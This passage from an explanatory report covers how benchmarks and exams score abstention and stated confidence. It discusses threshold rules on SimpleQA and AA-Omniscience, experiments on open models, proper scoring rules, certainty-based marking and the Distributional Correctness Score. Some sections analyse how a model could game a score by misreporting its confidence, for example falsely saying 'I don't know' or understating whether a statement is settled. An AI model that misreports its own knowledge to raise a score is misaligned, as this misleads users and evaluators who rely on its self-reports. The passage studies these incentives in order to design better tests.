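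They tested the rule on four leading models of late 2025, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored lower than a model that always abstains. The table gives the scores, as quoted in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), on the penalty scale, where abstaining earns 0. The last column, calculated from the formula above, gives the highest accuracy each model could have had on the questions it answered.

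| Model | Points per question, t = 0.75 | Points per question, t = 0.9 | Highest possible accuracy on answered questions, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 | 77% |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 | 80% |

Gemini 3 Pro's −1.50, for example, becomes −0.15 on the scale that rewards abstaining. That score means the model was right on 75% of the questions if it answered all of them, or on 60% of those it answered if it answered only half. The prompt told these models to answer only if they were at least 90% likely to be right. They adjusted in the right direction but by far too little, since none was right more than about 80% of the time when it answered.

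### Benchmarks that subtract a point for errors

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark with a penalty of 1. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The score is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

which is the old R − W rule expressed as a percentage. A penalty of 1 never makes abstaining pay on a true/false test, but the questions in AA-Omniscience ask for names, dates and numbers. A model's best guess may have only a 5% chance of being right, so the penalty gives it a reason to abstain.

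When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, which put its score at about −10.

Jackson and colleagues consider it a limitation that silence ranks fourth, and suggest reducing the penalty to half a point in a later version. The threshold for answering would then fall from 50% to 33%, so models would gain from giving some answers that were more likely wrong than right. Silence seems to rank fourth more because of how the models performed than because of a fault in the rule, since the other 33 models gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

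Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first with 67. In the company's earlier listing, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43. For the October 2026 revision, the company removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so the revision doesn't explain the rise. The score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so readers can work out roughly how each model's answers divide up.

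| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or only partly right | Wrong, as a share of everything not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, original questions | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, before the revision | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, revised questions | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from answering more questions correctly. When Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time, slightly more often than Claude 4.1 Opus did. The last column is an imperfect measure of caution because the question sets differ, and a model that answers more questions correctly may fail mainly on those with a plausible wrong answer.

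With a penalty of 9, the same Fable 5.2 answers would score about −29, well below the score for abstaining on every question. The model might have abstained more if the prompt had stated that penalty, but the benchmark's prompt doesn't state the actual penalty of 1 either. It says only that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. That isn't enough to determine whether a model that is 60% sure should answer. With a penalty of 1 it should, so a model that takes the warning to require near-certainty will score lower.

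Artificial Analysis also publishes the last column of the table as a separate measure, the hallucination rate. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%, but a model with only 1.7 billion parameters is next at 8%, and in the earlier listing a model with about one billion had the lowest rate, 1%. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and leading models have far more of them.) A very small model can correctly answer few hard questions about law or medicine, but it can still achieve a low hallucination rate by rarely answering. A model that never answers has a rate of zero, so the measure is informative only alongside accuracy.

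Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests that make up the company's main index of model ability. The index therefore now includes a penalty for errors, as Kalai and colleagues wanted, but without the stated threshold they also proposed.

### Whether models follow a stated rule

Announcing a threshold helps only if models act on it. Moon tested whether they do, using 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. Three came from each of four openly published models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Developers had trained the first checkpoint of each model on example answers and the second on people's or models' preferences between answers. The third was the version they released.

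The 1,000 questions were short trivia questions with known answers, half from the TriviaQA collection and half from PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. Moon added Kalai and colleagues' rule to each question at several thresholds. On 500 of the questions, Moon also compared prompts with and without the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average percentage of questions on which the 12 checkpoints abstained.

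| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although the rule requires abstention to rise. The line also had a large effect when the prompt contained no scoring rule.

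Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, but without the extra line it had plenty of room and fell instead. Four other models that Moon tested abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions with the extra line, and the increase from 0.5 to 0.9 raised their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

Individual questions provide another check. If a model's confidence in its answer doesn't depend on the threshold, it may switch from answering to abstaining as the threshold rises, but it should never switch from abstaining to answering. Moon compared each checkpoint's decisions at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, without the extra line. The share of questions with at least one switch from abstaining to answering ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% and averaged 13.5%. The released version of OLMo 3 had the highest share. Moon notes that noise may have caused some of these switches and that mentioning a high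 threshold could itself change a model's confidence, so the share isn't a simple failure rate.

With the extra line, decisions were much more consistent, mainly because the models abstained on almost everything. At a threshold of 0.5, the released OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of the 500 questions. When Moon told it never to abstain, it got 32% of those 483 right. Because 32% is below the threshold, abstaining on all of them was better than answering all of them, but it also meant withholding around 150 correct answers.

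Without the extra line, all 12 checkpoints scored lower at a threshold of 0.75 than they would have by abstaining on every question, by between 0.23 and 1.08 points per question. When they had to answer every question, they got only 35% to 61% right. A poor score could therefore reflect ignorance rather than bad decisions about when to answer. To separate the two, Moon ran a test in which the prompt showed a model its own answer, gave a probability that the answer was correct so the model didn't have to estimate it, stated the scoring rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain.

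A model that followed the rule would switch from abstaining to answering when the stated probability passed the threshold. For thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the released OLMo 3 switched at about 0.55, 0.64 and 0.68. In the released Tulu 3, the estimated switching point was far lower and fell as the threshold rose. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a measure of response to the threshold, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly. A model that switches gradually scores low even if it switches around the right place, but gradual switching doesn't fully explain these models' low scores.

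Several models did better when Moon removed the question and the answer and left only the numbers. The average rose to 0.182, and the three Tulu 3 checkpoints rose from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. Part of the models' difficulty seems to be applying the rule to their own answers. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the probability in the prompt, so the test doesn't fully isolate their ability to apply a threshold.

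The models had usable information about which answers were right. In a new chat, Moon asked each model whether its earlier answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "True". Moon adjusted these probabilities using questions with known answers, then applied the threshold outside the model, keeping only answers above it. With this method, the models answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, whereas models with the "I abstain" line answered between 7% and 9% at all three. The method scored clearly higher than the "I abstain" line at 0.5 but not at 0.75, and the gain at 0.9 was tiny.

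The adjustment doesn't always carry over to new questions. When Moon adjusted the probabilities using TriviaQA and applied the same adjustment to PopQA, the method answered too many questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored lower than it would have by answering none.

Moon also trained the released OLMo 3 to follow the rule, using thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%. A version trained at four thresholds followed the rule better, answering 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, but asking for a short reply also removed its caution.

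Other open models responded to the threshold only slightly more. Moon tested eight, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With the extra line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by between −0.6 and +4.8 percentage points. The extra line can also lower a model's score. At a threshold of 0.75, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 abstained on 36% of the questions when given only the scoring rule, and scored 0.33 points per question more than it would have by abstaining on all of them. With the extra line, it abstained on 98% and lost nearly all of that gain.

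These results concern open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, answering short trivia questions. The four leading models in the Nature study abstained more at higher thresholds. Moon ran the same kind of test on the four small released models, using 200 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and none abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75. At 0.75, the released OLMo 3 answered only 24 of the 200 questions and got them all wrong. Leading models seem to follow a stated threshold partly and small ones hardly at all, so it isn't safe to assume that the newest models ignore it as the small ones do.

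### How the wording of the prompt changes abstention

Moon also worded the same 0.75 threshold in different ways. The model abstained 20% of the time under the original rule and 24% when the rule was stated as points for right and wrong answers. It abstained 35% of the time when a paraphrase offered 0.75 points for replying "I don't know", and 10% when another told it to answer only if more than 75% sure and otherwise to abstain. An instruction to say "I don't know" if it didn't know, with no threshold mentioned, produced 55% abstention, more than any of these versions of the rule.

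It isn't clear why the "I abstain" line raises abstention so much. The line names a reply and also forbids anything except that reply or an answer. Moon could not fully separate the two effects, but found that asking for short replies lowered abstention, to 9%, so brevity alone is an unlikely explanation. The version with points also named a reply, "I don't know", but did not have a large effect, so naming a reply is not always enough.

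Other studies that Moon summarises found similar effects. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an explicit instruction about saying "I don't know" caused a collapse in the share of questions answered by Llama-3-8B, a small open model. *Penalty-framed no-valid-option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) studied multiple-choice questions with no correct option and found that an instruction to abstain changed the abstention rate more than the size of the penalty did.

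Zong and colleagues also found that models' willingness to answer depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors. A respondent that maximises its expected score would have no reason to treat them differently. If an abstention earns r and a wrong answer loses L, answering pays when

p − (1 − p)L > r, or p > (r + L)/(1 + L)

With no reward for abstaining and a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the threshold for answering is 50%. Either giving half a point for abstaining or increasing the penalty to 3 raises it to 75%, so the two changes should have the same effect on the choice to answer. In Moon's experiment, however, increasing the reward barely changed anything. Moon suggests that the findings are consistent if whether the prompt rewards abstaining at all matters much more than the size of the reward.

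Adding an answer option can have a similar effect to an instruction. According to Moon's summary, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM abstention can be a prompt artifact, in addition to genuine uncertainty* that adding "Unknown" to true/false items inflated abstention. The title allows for both causes, and a score doesn't show which one caused an abstention. Suppose a model marks 80 of 100 settled statements correctly when it can choose only "true" or "false", for an R − W score of 60, and an "Unknown" option then attracts 20 of its answers. If the option attracts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the model loses about 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and its score falls to 48. If the option attracts only the 20 wrong answers, the score rises to 80.

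"Unknown" can also mean either that the respondent doesn't know or that nobody does. A model that tends to pick "Unknown" regardless of the statement makes neither judgment, but it would still earn credit whenever the answer key is "Unknown", and would appear to recognise that the question is open.

The stakes do affect larger models somewhat. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) told leading models the rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions. Moon reports that the models refused more often as the penalty rose, but didn't make the choices that would have earned the most points. They chose better when the researchers presented the decision on its own, or divided the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

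Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal evidence that language models use confidence to drive behaviour*, also found that large models abstained more at higher thresholds but did not follow the thresholds closely. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, where even a doubtful answer is usually worth giving. *Are LLM decisions faithful to verbal confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the stated penalty, but scored better when the researchers applied a threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards.

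Developers can also build the penalty into training. *Honesty over accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) describes a method for this called Reinforced Hesitation. According to Moon, a single model trained to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt responded only weakly. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better, and at high penalties they beat a threshold applied from outside. This suggests that training can make a model more cautious, but that teaching it to adjust its caution on request is harder. That is an obstacle for the proposal of Kalai and colleagues, which depends on one model adjusting to many thresholds. Moon's version with four training thresholds gives some reason to think the obstacle can be overcome.

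### Cautious models and cautious students

In exams, too, the number of blanks depends on both knowledge and willingness to guess. When the Maastricht medical students had to replace their "don't know" answers, they beat chance by about five points. Moon's instruction never to abstain tests models in the same way. OLMo 3 correctly answered 32% of the questions it had declined. This shows much more hidden knowledge than the students' five points, because a blind guess at an open trivia question is almost never right.

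Students respond to instructions and stakes, but they all read the same exam paper, and researchers have linked their caution to fairly lasting traits such as personality. A model's caution can depend on a single line of the prompt, and the same line affects different models differently. With the scoring rule at 0.75 and no extra line, the released OLMo 3 abstained on 70% of Moon's questions and the released OLMo 2 on 6%. With the "I abstain" line and no scoring rule, OLMo 3 abstained on 58% and OLMo 2 on 81%, so which model appears more cautious depends on the prompt.

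A benchmark that reports abstention rates should repeat the test with several wordings. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it chooses to answer. Exam boards rarely need to check whether decisions change with the threshold, because they give all their students the same penalty. For models, this is the only one of the three measures that can show whether the stated rule had any influence.

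The wording a test accepts as an abstention also matters for honesty. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer and the threshold for answering is 0.9. If it replies "I abstain", it follows the rule without claiming anything about its knowledge. But if the test requires "I don't know", the model earns the most points by saying it doesn't know something it thinks it probably knows. A high penalty can therefore reduce false statements about the world while encouraging misleading ones about the model itself. Allowing the model to reply with its answer and "80%" removes this problem.

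## Scoring stated confidence instead of true or false

A respondent who marks a statement "true" may be 51% or 99% sure of it, and the answer sheet looks the same. A "don't know" answer shows only that the respondent's confidence fell below some threshold, which the examiner may not know. A stated probability gives both the answer and the confidence, and readers can apply their own thresholds.

*Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items* (Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys, 1978) uses a vocabulary question to illustrate what is lost in right/wrong marking. A student asked which of five words is closest in meaning to "whelp" might rule out three and put 60% on "puppy" and 40% on "duck". Right/wrong marking gives this student either the same credit as someone who knows the word or the same zero as someone who has no idea.

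### Rules that reward honest probabilities

The simplest way to score a probability is to award the model the probability it placed on the truth, but this rewards exaggeration. Suppose a model is 70% sure that a statement is true and reports a probability r. Its expected score is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), or 0.3 + 0.4r, which is highest when the model reports 100%. A proper scoring rule instead gives a model its best expected score when it reports its real probability.

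The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950 as a way to check weather forecasts. Let y be 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false. The score is

(r − y)²

averaged over all the statements, so lower is better. To see that it is proper, suppose the respondent's real probability is q. The expected score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q − 2qr + r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

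The respondent has no control over q(1 − q). The other term, (r − q)², is zero when r equals q and positive otherwise, so any misreport makes the expected score worse.

The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability that the respondent gave to the correct answer. Its expected value is −q ln r − (1 − q) ln(1 − r), which is also lowest at r = q. The two rules differ most in how they treat confident errors. A respondent who gives 99% to a false statement scores 0.98 under the Brier rule and 4.6 under the logarithmic rule. One who gives it 100% scores 1 under the Brier rule but infinity under the logarithmic rule, so examiners who use logarithms usually cap the score.

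This difference can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model assigns 99.9% confidence to every answer and gets 95 out of 100 right, while another assigns 90% to every answer and gets 94 right. The first model has the better Brier score, 0.050 against 0.058, but the worse logarithmic score, 0.35 against 0.24. Both rules are proper, so the choice between them depends on how much a very confident error should matter.

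### What a fixed penalty leaves out

A fixed error penalty also gives respondents a reason to consult their real confidence, but only to decide whether it exceeds the penalty's answering threshold, t. If we multiply all the scores by 1 − t, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t and an abstention scores 0. Compared with someone who answers whenever they would be right and abstains otherwise, a respondent then loses t by giving a wrong answer and 1 − t by withholding a right one.

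Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, show that proper rules for true/false outcomes are weighted mixtures of such single-threshold losses, a result they credit to work from 1966 and 1989. For the Brier score, the weights are equal. Suppose a respondent gives probability r to an answer. If the answer is wrong, the respondent loses t at every threshold below r. If it is right, the respondent loses 1 − t at every threshold from r upwards. Adding up these losses and doubling them gives

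- wrong answer: 2 ∫₀ʳ t dt = r²
- right answer: 2 ∫ᵣ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − r)²

which is the Brier score. The logarithmic score gives each threshold a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), according to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), so a threshold of 99% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

A benchmark with a threshold of 75% can't distinguish a model that is 76% sure of an answer from one that is 99% sure, because both should answer, or one that is 10% sure from one that is 74% sure, because both should abstain. Testing at several thresholds, as Kalai and colleagues did, recovers some of this information. If a model states a probability, researchers can calculate its loss at every threshold from a single reply. Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting these losses against the threshold. A model with lower losses at every threshold is better under every proper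 scoring rule, but if the curves cross, the ranking can depend on the choice of rule.

### Certainty-based marking

The idea of asking students for probabilities owes much to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who wrote in 1965 about partial knowledge in tests. As Poizner and colleagues summarise the argument, examiners should measure how much a student knows about each question instead of trying to separate knowing from guessing. Shuford, Albert and Massengill worked out suitable scoring rules a year later. The rules needed tables of logarithms or a computer, which made them awkward for ordinary exams.

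Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* describes a simpler scheme from University College London, now known as certainty-based marking. After each answer, students choose one of three confidence levels. The marks are as follows, where p is the probability that the answer is right.

| Confidence level | Right | Wrong | Expected mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | p |
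| 2 | +2 | −2 | 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 |
| 3 | +3 | −6 | 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6 |

If a student's probability of being right is p, the expected mark is p at level 1, 4p − 2 at level 2 and 9p − 6 at level 3. Level 2 is therefore the best choice when p is between 2/3 and 0.8, and level 3 is best above 0.8. A student who is 70% sure can expect 0.7, 0.8 or 0.3 marks at the three levels, so level 2 is best. At 90%, the expected marks are 0.9, 1.6 and 2.1, so level 3 is best. On true/false questions, the six possible marks roughly follow the logarithmic score.

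A blank scores zero, and level 1 carries no penalty, so students never gain by leaving a question out. Cautious students can still lose marks by choosing too low a level, but they lose less than under R − W. A student who is 75% sure can expect 1 mark at level 2, 0.75 marks at level 1 and none for a blank.

Small changes to the marks can ruin the scheme. Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence-Based Marking*, discusses a similar version with penalties of 1, 2 and 3. The expected marks are then 2p − 1, 2(2p − 1) and 3(2p − 1), so level 3 is best whenever p is above one half. Students who follow a teacher's advice to choose a low level when unsure would score lower than those who always claim to be certain.

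Rashidi, Rezaei and Meysamie (2025), in *Comparison of Certainty-Based Marking (CBM) and Number Right Scoring (NRS)*, object that the top confidence level, level 3, may scare students away because a right answer earns 3 marks and a wrong one loses 6. But if a wrong answer lost only 3, level 3 would give a higher expected score than level 1 to anyone more than 60% sure, so a top level meant to signal strong confidence needs a penalty larger than its reward.

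### Trials with students

In the first trial at University College London, medical students used the scheme for voluntary practice on 376 true/false questions in physiology. They got 56% right at level 1, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3, each within the range where that level gives the highest expected score. Men chose level 3 for 58% of their answers and women for 31%. The men also got more answers right overall, and accuracy at each level was almost the same for both. A later comparison of 190 women and 141 men found no significant difference in accuracy at any level, either in practice or in exams. Both groups were more cautious in exams.

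The scheme also made the exams better measures of knowledge. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) covers 17 medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true/false questions and more than 300 students. Reliability was 0.924 with certainty-based marks and 0.887 with number-right scores. Part of that gain might come from stable differences in students' ability to judge their own confidence, rather than in medical knowledge. To check, Gardner-Medwin split each exam into odd and even questions. Certainty-based marks on one half predicted number-right scores on the other half slightly better than number-right scores did (average correlation of 0.829, compared with 0.814).

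That is good evidence that the confidence levels carry information about knowledge, though the gain is small. Gardner-Medwin had also raised the marks of students who were over- or underconfident, by 1.2% on average, so the figures are partly corrected for poor calibration. Underconfidence was more common, leading to an increase of more than 2% on 18% of papers, compared with 3% of papers for overconfidence.

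Other trials are less encouraging. Poizner and colleagues gave 507 psychology students fact sheets on obscure subjects such as Kentucky rifles, each with just enough information to rule out a set number of the five options. If students had used the fact sheets and the logarithmic rule perfectly, the reliability of their probability scores would have been 1. In practice it was about the same as the 0.66 obtained when students merely ranked the options. This was still a clear improvement on right/wrong marking, with which a test would have had to be 1.63 times as long to be equally reliable. The researchers excluded two students who had misunderstood the probability scale or refused to cooperate.

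Leclercq, Jans and colleagues (2000), in *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity*, report that about half of the earlier studies found confidence marking more valid but less reliable than ordinary marking, and the rest found the opposite. They blame vague labels such as "fairly sure", scoring that rewarded lying, and a lack of training and feedback. In their vocabulary test, the stated confidence of about 3,800 new university students in Belgium differed from their success rates by an average of 21 percentage points. *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (1997) compared seven methods and found none that was best for every subject. More able students judged their own knowledge better, so they could gain more from these methods.

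The marking scheme can also change who passes. Rashidi and colleagues marked 935 exam papers in Tehran using both number-right scoring and certainty-based marking, the latter with a three-level scheme with different marks. Of the 141 students who failed under number-right scoring, 34 passed under certainty-based marking, while 85 of the 794 who had passed now failed. We can't tell which set of decisions was better without a separate measure of the students' knowledge.

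### Calibration and discrimination

A respondent can be calibrated without knowing which statements are true. On a test with equal numbers of true and false statements, someone who answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated, because half of the statements are true, but the answers don't distinguish the true statements from the false ones. The Brier score is 0.25 on every statement, since (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)² are equal.

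Now suppose a respondent chooses "true" or "false" each time, always claims to be 95% sure, and is right 80% of the time. The Brier score is

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.1825

This respondent is overconfident, but its answers are more informative than answering "50%" every time. With a report of 0.95 and a success rate of 0.8, the formula from the proof splits the score into a calibration error of (0.95 − 0.8)² = 0.0225 and a remainder of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which reflects the respondent's mistakes. A researcher who knows the success rate can remove the calibration error by replacing every 95% with 80%, but no such adjustment can make the "50%" answers informative.

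Even after the correction, this respondent is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, so it has no discrimination. A respondent with the same number of right answers could score better by being more confident in those than in its wrong ones.

| Respondent | Right answers | Calibrated? | Discrimination? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50% | Yes | No | 0.25 |
| Always 95% | 80% | No | No | 0.1825 |
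| Always 80% | 80% | Yes | No | 0.16 |
| 100% on 60 of 100 statements, all right; 50% on the other 40, half right | 80% | Yes | Yes | 0.10 |

These scores are comparable because the respondents took the same test. On a test where 90% of the statements were true, a respondent who knew nothing about individual statements could score 0.09 by always answering "90%". *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) suggests dividing a Brier score by the score of such a naive respondent, so that 1 means doing no better than that respondent. The scores in the table then become 1, 0.73, 0.64 and 0.40.

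We can't tell from any of these numbers whether a respondent was sincere. A model that knows every answer but says "50%" throughout also scores 0.25, and it looks just as well calibrated as a model that doesn't know any of them. A proper scoring rule gives the false hedge a worse expected score than the model's real confidence would earn, but the score alone doesn't distinguish the hedge from ignorance.

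### The Distributional Correctness Score

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, takes a different approach to "I don't know" by treating it as one more option on which a model can place probability. For a multiple-choice question, let p_c be the probability on the correct answer, P_W the total on the wrong answers and p_IDK the probability on "I don't know". The Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) is

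DCS = (p_c − P_W)(1 − p_IDK)

The score runs from −1, when all confidence is on wrong answers, to +1, when all confidence is on the correct one. Putting all confidence on "I don't know" scores 0. Users can also weight p_c and P_W to penalize errors more or less heavily.

Suppose two models both put 40% on the correct answer. One puts 59% on wrong answers and 1% on "I don't know", and scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19. The other puts 21% on wrong answers and 39% on "I don't know", and scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = +0.12. Both would get the same accuracy score, since the correct answer is the most probable single response in each case.

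Burns tested six openly available models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, on 12 existing multiple-choice benchmarks. The probabilities came from the models' internal calculations, not from their responses to users. On six of the benchmarks, every model had a negative average score. The highest average was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. That model answered 68% of the MMLU questions correctly. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, scores ranged from −0.34 to −0.44.

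Burns reads the negative scores as a sign of overconfidence, but scores also depend on the number of answer options, so comparing them across benchmarks is risky. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four answers and "I don't know" scores (0.2 − 0.6) × 0.8 = −0.32. With two answers, the same even spread scores 0. In Burns's results, 23 of the 24 averages on the four two-option benchmarks were above zero, while the six benchmarks with only negative averages mostly have four or more options.

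DCS is not a proper scoring rule, and Burns did not intend it to be one. If a model is 70% sure of one answer to a true/false question and reports 70% and 30%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.16. If it instead reports 100% for that answer, its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With the default weights, the best strategy is to put 100% on the likeliest answer if its probability is above 50%, and otherwise to put 100% on "I don't know". A model trained to maximise DCS would therefore learn to behave as it would under a fixed penalty of 1, and its reported probabilities would lose the detail that the score was designed to capture. DCS is more useful for describing models that were not trained on it.

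Burns defends the choice by saying that benchmark questions, unlike forecasts, have "deterministic facts of the matter", so there is no point in asking for calibrated probabilities. But a probability can describe the respondent's uncertainty about a fixed fact, as in Gardner-Medwin's example of someone who is 70% confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The defence also doesn't apply to statements without a settled truth value.

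### Asking two questions

Every score in this section except DCS compares a probability with an outcome, and DCS needs a correct answer. "A man of 180 cm is tall" has neither. If a test writer marks it true anyway, the Brier score, like R − W, rewards respondents for predicting the writer's opinion. If a panel of experts replaces the writer, respondents are rewarded for predicting the panel's opinion instead. Unresolved statements are easier to handle because researchers can keep the replies and score them if the evidence arrives, but they have no score until then.

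A single probability is also as ambiguous as "it is unclear", since 50% can mean either that the model doesn't know the answer or that the statement is a borderline case. Evaluators can distinguish these by asking for two probabilities, one that the statement is settled and one that it is true if it is settled.

| Statement | What the respondent knows | Settled? | True, if settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
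| There are 25 primes below 100 | Has counted them | 99% | 99% |
| Bissau is in Congo | Has never heard of Bissau | 97% | 50% |
| A man of 180 cm is tall | Recognises a borderline case | 5% | 50% |

The Brier score extends to this format. Let s be the reported probability that the statement is settled, and let z be 1 if the answer key marks it as settled and 0 if not. The score is

(s − z)² + z(r − y)²

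so the report on truth counts only where there is a truth value in the key. If the respondent's real probabilities are a and q, the same algebra as before gives an expected score of

(s − a)² + a(1 − a) + a[(r − q)² + q(1 − q)]

which is lowest when s = a and r = q. Honesty is the best policy on both questions.

This works only if respondents must answer both questions every time. Suppose a benchmark lets them skip the question about truth whenever they put the chance that a statement is settled below 50%. The respondent who has never heard of Bissau can expect a score of 0.27 by answering honestly. It can improve its expected score to 0.26 by falsely reporting a 49% chance that the statement is settled, instead of 97%, and skipping the question about truth.

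Exams offer a partial precedent. Leclercq and colleagues gave 50 students at the University of Liège a test of 15 multiple-choice questions, seven of which had a general answer such as "missing data to decide" or "an absurdity in the question makes it meaningless". Students also rated their confidence in each answer on a six-point scale from 0% to 100%, so they could distinguish being 80% sure that a question had no answer from being unsure of the answer.

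The extra question has drawbacks. Poizner and colleagues found that students fell well short of what a probability scale could deliver in theory, and a second probability gives respondents another chance to make mistakes. The question also doesn't separate unknowable facts from borderline cases, since both would get a low probability of being settled. And the scoring rule needs a key that marks which statements are settled, so the test writer has to make that judgment before anyone can score the respondent's answer.

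## Adding a third category to the answer key

A scoring rule can reward honest reports about whether a statement is settled only if someone has first decided which statements are. A test writer who meets a statement with no settled truth value can drop it, mark it true or false anyway, or add a third key, "unsettled". (Some examiners avoid the choice by using the whole spread of a panel's answers as the key.)

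### Dropping statements or forcing an answer

The simplest approach is to drop items that raters disagree on. *Evaluation of Situational Judgment Tests in student selection in Indonesia* (Soemantri, Findyartini and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of professional behaviour for applicants to a medical school. Applicants read about a situation, such as a first-year student who can't study because he has no laptop, and rate possible responses on a four-point scale from "very appropriate" to "very inappropriate". A panel of 102 teachers, hospital staff, alumni and junior doctors, together with 20 medical students, rated the responses first. The researchers kept a response only if at least 70% of the panel chose the same side of the scale. This removed 176 of the 588 responses, or 30%.

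This rule removes the cases on which informed people disagree most, so the test can't show whether an applicant recognises a hard case. Some disputed cases still remain, since a response with 71% agreement stays in. Judging items one at a time can also unintentionally shift the balance of the whole test. After the researchers made later cuts for statistical reasons, items on self-awareness fell from 23% of a 282-item version to 14% of the final 128.

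Dropping unsettled statements is a more serious loss for an honesty test. If every remaining statement is settled, "it is unsettled" is always a wrong answer, so a model is never penalized for not giving it. A model that states contested opinions as facts then scores the same as one that flags them as contested. Dropping these statements is still reasonable if the test measures only whether models tell the truth about settled facts, and nobody presents the score as a measure of honesty in general.

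Forcing a statement into "true" or "false" rewards a model for agreeing with the test writer, as with the man who is 180 cm tall. It makes sense where a convention settles the answer. If a railway timetable lists no train at 3:15, "there is a train at 3:15" is false, because timetables are supposed to be complete. But if an encyclopedia doesn't mention a town, we can't conclude that the town doesn't exist.

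### "It is unsettled" and "I don't know"

A third category in the answer key needs a matching reply. "I don't know" is unsuitable because it describes the respondent's knowledge and could be given even when the question has an answer. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UA-Bench, a benchmark that makes models distinguish uncertainty in the question from their own. A model must give an answer, write "Data Uncertain" if the question is ambiguous or lacks information, or write "Model Uncertain" if the question has an answer that the model can't reach. The key for unanswerable questions is "Data Uncertain". No question has "Model Uncertain" as a fixed key, because that reply is right only for a model that would otherwise get an answerable question wrong.

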